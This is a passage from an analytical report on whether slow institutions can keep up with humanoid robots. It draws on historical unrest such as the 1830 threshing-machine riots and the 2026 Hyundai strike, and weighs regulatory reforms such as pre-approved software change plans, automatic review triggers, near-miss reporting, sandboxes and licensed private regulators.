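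In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They identified machines from farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of parishes with at least one.

Farmers might have avoided buying threshing machines where they feared unrest, which would distort a comparison of parishes with and without them. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Only wheat was profitable to thresh by machine, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay, so parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to their workers' willingness to riot. These parishes also had fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no calmer in earlier decades. The machines were therefore probably a cause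 of the riots, alongside a bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium.

By this method, each extra advertised machine led to about 6.5 more riots. The effect per machine in use was smaller, because most machines were never advertised. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had one advertised in a newspaper. If that share of about one in nine is typical, each machine in use led to closer to 0.7 more riots.

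The riots also depended on whether workers had other ways to make a living. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where people could find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both comparisons as tentative. England had a welfare system, the Poor Laws, but it was under growing strain. The data were too limited to show whether better relief would have prevented riots.

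| | Threshing machines | US industrial robots | Humanoids in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Faster after 1810 | Fourfold from 1993 to 2007 | Very fast, from a tiny base |
| Workers affected | Farm labourers, the largest group of workers in most counties | Mostly factory workers, a small share of the total | A few factory and warehouse workers |
| Other work | Scarce far from towns | Available, often in services | Available, unless humanoids can do that too |
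| Political reaction | Riots | Some shift in votes | Union disputes |

Humanoids would resemble threshing machines more closely if they suddenly took over the main source of income in places with few other jobs, perhaps including towns that depend on one large warehouse. This has not happened yet, and Caprettini and Voth say unrest from technological unemployment has been rare so far.

The riots were unusually violent, but they did not overthrow the government. The army suppressed them, and courts passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out few of them. The unrest also seems to have helped push slow institutions to reform, including by widening the right to vote in 1832.

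### Russia and Weimar Germany

Liu cites two cases in which the political order collapsed. In late Tsarist Russia, industry grew quickly while most people had little political representation. In Weimar Germany, the number of unemployed people rose from under 1.3 million in mid-1929 to over 6 million in early 1932, and Hitler took power in January 1933. Liu calls the cases illustrative rather than predictive, and says that slow institutions were only one of several causes.

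These cases can't support a stronger claim, partly because Liu chose them for their rapid change and weak institutions. Estimating how often that combination ends in collapse would also require studying countries that survived it. In the United States, for example, about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1933, but constitutional government continued.

Neither case involved machines replacing workers on a large scale. Russian industrialisation brought peasants into factories, and the revolutions of 1905 and 1917 both came during wars that were going badly for Russia. German unemployment came mainly from the Depression and a banking crisis.

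The German case is also better described as help being withdrawn than as help arriving late. Germany introduced national unemployment insurance in 1927, two years before the slump. In March 1930 its last government with a parliamentary majority fell in a dispute over how to pay for that insurance, and later governments cut benefits. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues reported in 2021 that the Nazi vote rose more in districts where spending cuts and tax rises were harsher. This supports the idea that losing help can radicalise people, but a faster legislature would not have helped if it had used its speed to make cuts.

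### Strikes and burnt cars

The largest labour dispute involving humanoids so far took place at Hyundai Motor in South Korea. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, and plans to use Atlas in a car plant in Georgia from 2028 and later in other factories. In January 2026 the Korean union warned against deploying the robots. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the union later demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI", and that more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted in June to authorise a strike. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) puts the vote at 92%, probably as a share of those who voted, and reports that the union wanted a veto over the robots.

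Accounts differ on how much the strike was about robots. The union was also demanding 30% of the previous year's net profit as a bonus. In July Hyundai insisted that the dispute concerned pay and conditions, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, names robotics as one of the key obstacles to a deal. But 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*, lists pay, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, but not robots.

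The members stopped work for a total of 60 hours, including the union's first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reports losses of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, over twice the minimum Lee gives. In a deal reached on 25 August, Hyundai agreed to share information about new technologies and hire 500 technical workers. The reported terms do not include a veto over robots or a guarantee of employment. About 62% of voters, or 48% of all members, accepted the deal.

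The conflict was expensive, but it was hardly a sign of political breakdown. The union followed a legal procedure and reached a settlement more than a year before the first robots are due to start regular work. Bargaining can therefore happen before deployment, at least for workers with a strong union. But the robots will start elsewhere. By October, Hyundai and Boston Dynamics were training Atlas in Georgia, according to The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026).

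Attacks on robots are more dramatic but harder to interpret. In *The Robot Revolution Will Trigger New Fault Lines for Democracies*, Hiebert, a political risk analyst, cites burnt Waymo taxis and hitchBOT, a harmless hitchhiking robot that someone decapitated in Philadelphia in 2015. Hiebert expects humanoids to provoke a new populism and perhaps political violence.

Attacks on driverless cars don't yet show that slow institutions are turning robot adoption into political instability. A crowd set fire to a Waymo taxi in San Francisco during Lunar New Year in 2024, apparently without any political demand. In Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned several more during protests against immigration raids. The cars were conspicuous and had nobody inside to defend them. Economic opposition was clearer in Wuhan, where a taxi company petitioned the city in 2024 to restrict Baidu's driverless taxis.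 Nobody seems to have published the rate of attacks per vehicle, so we can't tell whether hostility is growing or there are just more cars to attack.

### Ageing societies and welfare states

Some people expect humanoids to stabilise politics because ageing countries are short of workers. Japan's population aged 15 to 64 has fallen from about 87 million in 1995 to under 74 million. If robots do work that nobody is available to do, few people lose out. Karen Eggleston and colleagues reported in 2021 that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers than similar homes without them, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. Those robots were mainly lifting aids and monitors, so they helped carers instead of replacing them.

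A national labor shortage doesn't protect every worker. South Korea has one of the world's lowest birth rates, and Hyundai's workers still feared for their jobs. Their union also wanted the retirement age to rise from 60 to 65, which implies that many of them hoped to work longer. A 58-year-old welder would gain little from a job opening at a care home three hours away that pays less.

The other hopeful argument is that a good welfare state can absorb the shock. Jacobs and colleagues report that Daphne Halikiopoulou and Tim Vlandas compared European countries and found that higher unemployment increased far-right support where benefits and job protection were weak, but not where they were strong. Colantone adds, in Bocconi University's summary, that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so there is money to tax, whereas competition from imports can destroy whole industrial districts.

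Individual countries fit the pattern less closely. Unemployment in Greece and Spain passed 25% in 2013, and both gave the unemployed less support than northern Europe did. The neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn had entered the Greek parliament in 2012, but no comparable party won seats in Spain's national parliament until 2019. In Sweden, which has a generous welfare state and much lower unemployment, the radical-right Sweden Democrats won 20.5% of the vote in 2022. Immigration, party history and electoral rules matter too. The European study of robot exposure found an effect on voting even though it covered mostly generous welfare states.

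Automation may also be harder to compensate for than ordinary unemployment. Jane Gingrich, whom Jacobs and colleagues quote, argues that affected workers risk losing status as well as income. Exposed workers tend to want more redistribution but less spending on things like training. Yet politicians in the 33 parliaments mentioned that kind of help about nine times as often as compensation. Jacobs and colleagues also cite research in which negotiating over automation, as Hyundai's union did, reduced voting against the government.

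These comparisons set generous countries against less generous ones, but a generous system can be slow, so they don't isolate the speed of support, which is central to the argument about slow institutions. Unemployment benefit is usually quick because the law already exists, but it goes only to people who have lost their jobs. Most of the British routine workers never lost theirs, and in the research on voting, the people who moved towards the populist right were those who kept routine jobs, so faster benefits would not have reached them.

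## Can rules be made to keep up, and at what cost?

Most reformers want to change the procedure for making rules, because speed alone would not solve all of these problems. They propose settling some questions in advance, collecting better information or giving decisions to somebody else. Many of their proposals are forms of adaptive regulation, in which rules include monitoring, review dates or triggers for revision. Hardly anyone has tried them on humanoids, so the evidence comes mainly from fields such as medical devices, air pollution and finance.

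### Rules with a review date

Lawmakers can try to keep a rule current by setting a date to reconsider it. American presidents from Carter to Clinton ordered agencies to review their old regulations, with little visible effect. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for more effective programmes. They define planned adaptation as an authority committing in advance to reconsider a rule and gathering new evidence for the review. Only five of the 32 American initiatives they examined qualified. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept its promise. The US road safety agency studied the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of none it had revised as a result.

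Air pollution is the most developed example. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on six pollutants every five years, and outside scientists check the evidence before officials decide whether to change them. The agency has often missed the deadline, and some reviews began only after lawsuits. Even so, the reviews changed what it regulates. The agency first aimed its limits on airborne particles at visible smoke, then at particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and later at those smaller than 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones more strongly to illness. Congress had also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the reviews.

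A review date gives people a reason to collect data, because research on a question is hard to fund once an agency has treated it as settled. For example, if ISO publishes its standard for balancing robots in 2028, a review in 2031 could use failure rates that makers had to record in the meantime. ISO already reviews every standard at least every five years, but this does not oblige anyone to gather evidence, and the 2014 standard for service robots still remained current for more than twelve years.

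Agencies mostly dislike planned adaptation. Officials told McCray and colleagues that agency budgets for writing new rules were already stretched. Inspectors may find it harder to enforce a rule that could soon change, and companies may prefer a poor rule to an unstable one. Where planned adaptation exists, the pressure for it came from outside the agencies, often from Congress. A statute would probably have to require a robot regulator to review its rules, and give somebody the right to sue if it did not.

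### Approving future software in advance

A review every five years can't keep up with software that changes every month. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to handle frequent changes to medical devices. A maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But since December 2022, the law has also let makers submit a plan of future changes for approval. Once the plan is approved, they can make those changes without applying again, provided the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

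FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that makers describe the changes they plan, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker has to set the pass marks for the tests in advance. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update of this kind to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original when tested on patients whose data had not been used to train it. It also had to perform no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

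A similar plan for the Rotterdam warehouse robot might let the maker retrain the AI model every month to handle boxes better, but not to raise its walking speed or add tasks. Before each release, the maker would run 3,000 trials in which a dummy moves into the robot's path, and the robot would have to avoid the dummy every time. The robot's stopping time would also have to stay within 0.05 seconds of the 0.80 seconds measured when the outside body approved the plan. If every version passed the dummy trials, the first four months might go as follows.

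| Month | New version | Stopping time | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Grips wet boxes better | 0.81 seconds | Release |
| June | Takes shorter routes | 0.84 seconds | Release |
| July | Carries boxes more smoothly | 0.87 seconds | Hold for outside review |
| August | New model that also lifts sacks overhead | Not relevant, because the plan excludes new tasks | Apply for a new assessment |

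The July version stops only 0.03 seconds later than the June version, so it would have passed a comparison with the previous month. But if the maker could add 0.05 seconds every month, the robot might take 0.6 seconds longer to stop by the end of a year. Comparing each version with the original prevents this.

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses such a comparison to manage updates to medical AI. The system sorts each new version into one of four categories (approve, approve with conditions, send for clinical review or reject) and can separately raise an alarm about the version already in use. In one test, a new model for predicting sepsis detected 70.2% of cases, above the fixed minimum of 66%. The system still sent it for review because the original had detected 72.3% and the rules allowed a loss of only 1.5 percentage points. When the researchers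 fed in badly corrupted data, the system rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one. A humanoid maker in that position would have no safe version to install, so its plan should specify what the robots do then, such as sitting down and waiting.

The researchers chose these thresholds for illustration and engineered the faults, so the test shows only that the decision rules work as designed. They also point out that American and European rules do not specify which measurements should trigger withdrawing an update, or at what level.

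Rare faults are harder to test for on a monthly schedule. If a robot passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the maker can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. Ten robots each doing one trial a minute could finish in five hours. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million trials would take three million trials without a failure, or about three weeks of continuous testing with 100 robots at that rate. Simulation would be quicker, but only for faults that the simulator reproduces.

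A change plan also covers only changes that the maker can foresee when applying for approval. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee them. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan also doesn't give blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A plan would therefore suit a small monthly correction better than a move to a new generation of model, such as AgiBot's move from GO-1 to GO-3.

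Few makers of AI medical devices use these plans, and the reasons are unclear. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The two studies probably used different methods, because if their counts were comparable, only 15 plans would remain for 2023 and 2025 combined.

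Ingold calls the FDA's approach "directly transferable" to robots, which seems too optimistic. Medical device makers have a reason to write a plan because it can spare them from applying for approval again. American home robots need no such approval before sale, so their makers lack that reason. Congress would first have to create an approval system, with its own costs and delays.

The method would fit more easily into European law. Under the Machinery Regulation, updates that a maker planned from the start are already mostly exempt from reassessment, usually without any outside check of the plan. Requiring approval of the plan would add that check. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception for changes defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

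### Triggers and automatic help

Liu proposes a system aimed more at jobs than at product safety. Large users of robots, and companies that install or connect them, would regularly report where the robots work, which model versions they run, which tasks they do, and how workers' hours change. Each supplier would be responsible for the decisions it controls, so a model developer might have to report changes to the model, while an installer might have to report changes to the robot's settings. When the reported figures crossed set thresholds, authorities would have to act. A fund would then support workers who lost out.

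Liu illustrates the thresholds with a warehouse operator. A review might start if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10%, or if one platform controls more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market. Liu calls these numbers illustrative, and nobody has tested them. The hypothetical cases below show how they would work.

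| What happens in a year | Robot hours | Worker hours in affected tasks | Largest platform's share | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots take over some of the carrying | +25% | −13% | 40% | Yes |
| Orders grow enough to keep workers busy | +25% | No change | 40% | No |
| Robots replace workers more slowly | +19% | −9% | 40% | No |
| One supplier wins most new contracts | +5% | −2% | 55% | Yes |

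The thresholds can catch changes that job statistics miss. In the earlier example of the warehouse that kept all 100 workers, carrying hours would still fall to zero. However, the thresholds would miss people a growing warehouse would have hired without robots, as in the second row.

Slow replacement is a more serious problem. If the changes in the third row continued for four years, robot hours would double and worker hours would fall by 31% without triggering a review. Percentages also work poorly for small numbers, because a second robot is a 100% increase and the first has no earlier figure to compare with. A better rule would add a minimum number of robot hours and compare each year with a fixed starting year as well as the previous one.

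The United States has had a similar problem with unemployment benefits. Its extended benefits programme, which dates from 1970, provides extra weeks of payments when unemployment in a state crosses a threshold. In the basic version, the rate among insured workers must be at least 5% and at least 20% above its average for the same period in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that many states were about to fail the second test. The programme had extended payments without a new law each time, but Congress had to amend it in December 2010, letting states compare the rate with a third earlier year so that payments could continue.

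In Liu's proposal, crossing a threshold could lead to advance notice for workers, retraining partly paid for by the firm, or a faster competition review. Opening a formal competition review is enough to end an institutional lag as Liu defines it, so the lag could look very short while workers were still waiting for help.

The adjustment fund is meant to shorten that wait. It would pay for retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of a worker's lost earnings. Unlike unemployment benefit, wage insurance could be designed to reach people who keep their jobs but work fewer hours. A levy of €0.50 per robot hour would raise €25,000 a year from a warehouse whose robots work 50,000 hours. If the average affected worker lost €3,000 a year and the fund replaced half, that money would cover about 16 people. A higher levy would help more workers, but Liu accepts that it might discourage useful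 robots.

Managers could also manipulate the figures, for instance by recording carrying as "checking". Liu suggests machine logs that auditors can inspect, outside verification and regular changes to the thresholds, with lighter duties for small deployments. Frequent reporting would cost more, but annual figures might be too old. In the delayed-correction model, a regulator loses control of a problem that doubles yearly if the regulator's information is more than 17 months old, and annual figures that take a few months to process can be nearly that old.

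### Near misses and risk tiers

For safety, Ingold wants makers to report near misses and unexpected autonomous behaviour as well as injuries. Ingold also wants one American body, which might be a lead agency or a new "National Robotics Safety Board", to be accountable for home robots.

The National Transportation Safety Board, one of the organisations McCray and colleagues studied, investigates aircraft accidents and near misses, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after critics accused the FAA and others of resisting its advice on faulty cargo doors. Authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. An independent robot board could similarly criticise a weak rule without defending its own earlier decisions.

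People also need a reason to report their mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the FAA generally does not penalise an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. A warehouse supervisor might need similar protection before reporting that a robot had nearly hit someone.

The board could receive more reports than it can handle. If 100,000 humanoids each had one near miss a month, it would receive 1.2 million reports a year. An analyst who read 40 a day, 220 days a year, would read 8,800, so the board would need about 136 analysts to read them all. Software could group similar reports, but somebody would still have to decide which groups were dangerous.

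Ingold would also match safety requirements to four tiers of risk:

1. Stationary devices such as smart speakers.
2. Mobile robots without arms that act autonomously, such as vacuum cleaners and delivery robots.
3. Mobile robots with autonomous arms, including most home humanoids.
4. Humanoids that care for children, patients or elderly people.

This would focus attention on the robots that could do the most harm, but one robot can move between tiers. A family might buy a tier 3 humanoid for housework and later ask it to help a frail grandfather out of bed, which is a tier 4 task. Delivery robots are in tier 2, although the Arizona lawsuit alleges that one caused serious injuries. Ingold concedes that the boundaries will feel arbitrary in borderline cases, and Paz would expect firms to design products around them. Paz recommends testing proposed rules in simulations of how firms might respond,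 then revising them as evidence comes in. The simulations could reveal some loopholes at little expense, but would miss any that the simulated firms cannot find.

Ingold's proposal for liability is more questionable. A maker that followed the safety framework for its tier would be liable only if it had been careless, while other makers would face strict liability. Makers would have a strong reason to comply, but people injured by a compliant robot would find it harder to win compensation. The EU's new product liability rules avoid this problem by applying strict liability to every maker. Ingold accepts that the idea also needs mature safety frameworks, which do not yet exist for robots.

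### Special zones and sandboxes

Japan has tried to learn about robots by relaxing some rules in limited areas. *Towards Integrated Governance for Intelligent Robots* (Weng, 2017) describes special zones in Fukuoka, Osaka, Gifu, Kanagawa and Tsukuba, where makers and regulators could discover unexpected risks before robots were used more widely. The zones also aimed to help Japan's robot industry and to settle safety, legal and ethical problems early. In Fukuoka, where the first zone opened in 2003, researchers from Waseda University tested a two-legged robot on public streets. Tsukuba's zone has a centre that tests personal care robots for safety certification.

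Weng concludes from a study of the zones that revising existing laws is not enough, and proposes one new act on robot safety and another on the ethics of using humanoids. Japan did apply some lessons from street trials in national law. Since April 2023, it has allowed small delivery robots on pavements throughout the country if the operator notifies the authorities. The change came almost 20 years after the first zone opened, although for much of that time there were few delivery robots to regulate.

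A regulatory sandbox similarly lets a company test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The best evidence comes from finance. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms in Britain's financial sandbox, which opened in 2016, raised about 15% more capital after entering than comparable firms outside it. This suggests that sandboxes help new companies but doesn't show whether they protect customers. Freyer and colleagues add that sandboxes are temporary and can't authorise a technology for large-scale use, so their value depends on whether policymakers apply the lessons to everyone else.

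Small trials also reveal little about rare injuries. If 100 robots each work 2,000 hours in a year without seriously injuring anyone, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 serious injuries per 100,000 hours. At that rate, 100,000 robots each working the same hours would cause 3,000 serious injuries a year. A successful trial is therefore a reason to allow a larger one, but not unlimited sales.

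Governments may also use trials to compete for companies. In 2015 Arizona's governor told state agencies to support tests of self-driving cars, and the state required no special permit. California required one, and in December 2016 it revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had not applied. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed the company. He suspended Uber's tests in March 2018, after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg. The lack of a special permit left the state with little information about how Uber supervised its cars, though it did not cause the crash.

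Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the economist George Stigler's explanation that a few firms with much at stake have more reason to influence rules than millions of people who each have a little at stake. In a sandbox, officials may also depend on the company for technical knowledge and want the trial to succeed. Publishing the results, including accidents and failed tests, would make such influence easier to notice.

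### Sharing authority with private and local bodies

Some reformers would move more decisions out of central government. Voluntary standards already do this, and they are easier to revise than statutes. Factory buyers can require a standard in their contracts, but few families would know whether a cheap imported robot met it. The people who will live or work with the robots are also less likely than makers to sit on the committees that write the standards. The EU partly compensates by paying for consumer groups and trade unions to take part in its standards bodies, but these groups cannot vote on the final text.

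Regulators can also require each company to write and follow its own safety plan. According to *Management-Based Regulation*, governments have used this approach for Australian workplaces, American mines and British railways. It uses what companies know about their own machines, but inspectors must still be able to recognise a bad plan.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark went further, proposing that the government set the required results, such as a maximum injury rate, and license private companies to regulate AI developers. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would audit the regulators and could withdraw their licences. This might work faster than a ministry because private regulators could hire specialists and change their tests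 without new legislation. In 2025 a Californian bill proposed a voluntary version that would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits, but it stalled in committee.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Europe has seen a similar danger with private certification. In 2010 French authorities discovered that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP had hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which had approved its quality system for years. PIP had deceived the certifier, but a Paris appeal court ruled in 2021 that the certifier had also been negligent. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent such failures, so the government would still need enough expertise to judge the regulators.

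Injury rates would also be hard to use for small companies. If the government allowed one serious injury per million robot hours, a maker with 100 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would expect one serious injury every five years at that limit. A year without injuries would therefore provide almost no evidence of whether its robots were safe. The private regulator would have to rely on tests, and the government would have to judge those tests itself.

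Private regulation also raises questions of legitimacy. Voters can remove a legislator who accepts too high an injury rate, but not a company that decides how to measure it. Having the government set the limit answers only part of this objection, because the company's choice of test can still determine whose injuries count. For example, a robot tested only around healthy adults may be much less safe around a child.

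The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority overlap. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police departments and found that small ones generally patrolled and answered calls at least as well as large ones. Crime laboratories suited a larger scale, because many small departments could share one. This suggests giving each task to a body of suitable size rather than centralising or decentralising everything.

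A city could decide where humanoids may walk, an employer and a union could agree how fast the robots work, and a national agency could order a maker to withdraw a faulty update. Places with different rules could also learn from each other. In 2017, for example, Virginia allowed delivery robots across the state, while San Francisco limited each company to three robots and the whole city to nine.

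Such arrangements protect people unevenly. A strong union can negotiate over robots, but a temporary worker in a small warehouse may have nobody to negotiate for them. Companies can move to places with weaker rules, as Uber did, and those that sell nationwide may face conflicting requirements. Some shared minimum rules and a central power to stop dangerous updates would reduce these problems, though each added central rule or power would leave less room for local experiments.

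### Acting before the effects are known

All of these reforms work better with information that may not exist yet. Where such information is missing, Collingridge recommended taking small steps and keeping mistakes easy to correct. In *The Management of Scale* (1992), he argued that technologies are especially inflexible if they come in large units, take a long time to build, need a lot of capital or depend on special infrastructure.

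By these criteria, humanoids are fairly flexible. Each unit is small, and a robot designed for human spaces requires fewer changes to the building than a fixed conveyor system. A warehouse could replace the robot with a person fairly easily if it still had someone who knew the job. Regulators could preserve this flexibility by requiring makers to keep the previous software version ready to reinstall, or by requiring essential services to keep enough trained staff to work without robots. Both measures cost money even if nothing goes wrong.

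The precautionary principle is a different way to deal with ignorance. Under the version governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions would keep a product off the market until its maker had shown it was safe.

Early caution can slow an industry's development. The Weng article describes Britain's "Red Flag Laws" of 1861 to 1896, which at one stage required a steam-powered road vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. According to the article, researchers blame these laws for the British car industry falling behind those of Germany and France. The laws may have contributed, but petrol cars appeared only in the mid-1880s, so the laws held them back for little more than a decade.

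Licensing before sale is a common form of precaution, and it has sometimes prevented great harm. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but relatively few in the United States. Licensing humanoids would be harder today because nobody has established how often a balancing controller fails. With such weak evidence, an agency could reject safe robots or approve dangerous ones.

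A government could combine licensing with Collingridge's small steps. Suppose it allowed a maker 100 robots in the first year, then ten times the previous year's number each year as long as nobody had been seriously injured. After a first year without a serious injury, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 injuries a year per 100 robots, so 1,000 robots could injure about 30 people in the second year. If that year also passed without a serious injury, the highest plausible rate would be ten times lower, and 10,000 robots could again injure about 30 people in the third. The same would be true of 100,000 robots in the fourth year if the third also passed without one. If the government had instead allowed 100,000 robots straight after the first year, they could have injured about 3,000 people.

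The maker would have to wait three years before operating on a large scale, which could bankrupt a small company and delay help for people who need it. Major software updates would also weaken the evidence from earlier years, so the government would need to decide when a maker had to go back a step. Even then, small steps cannot undo a death or recover a family's leaked recordings, so for such harms a check before sale is more useful than a promise to correct mistakes later.

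### Which delays the reforms would shorten

Reversible decisions and licensing do not shorten any of Liu's three lags directly, but they can limit the harm done while a lag lasts.

| Reform | Lag it mainly shortens | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reviews with new evidence | Institutional | Agencies miss the dates, or firms cannot plan |
| Pre-approved change plans | Institutional | Approved tests miss rare faults |
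| Deployment reporting | Observational | Firms manipulate figures, and small firms face high costs |
| Accountability across suppliers | Institutional | Suppliers dispute who controlled a decision |
| Automatic triggers | Institutional | Slow changes stay below the threshold |
| Adjustment funds | Distributive | Levies discourage useful robots |
| Near-miss reporting | Observational | Important warnings get lost among minor reports |
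| Risk tiers | Institutional | Firms design products to fit a lower tier |
| Special zones and sandboxes | Observational | Regulators promote the products they are testing |
| Voluntary standards | Institutional | Makers shape the rules, and some ignore them |
| Licensed private regulators | Institutional | Makers choose the most lenient regulator |
| Polycentric governance | Observational and institutional | Protection depends on where people live and work |
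| Reversible decisions | None directly | Alternatives cost money to maintain, and some harms are permanent |
| Licensing before sale | None directly | Useful robots arrive late, or weak evidence passes as proof |
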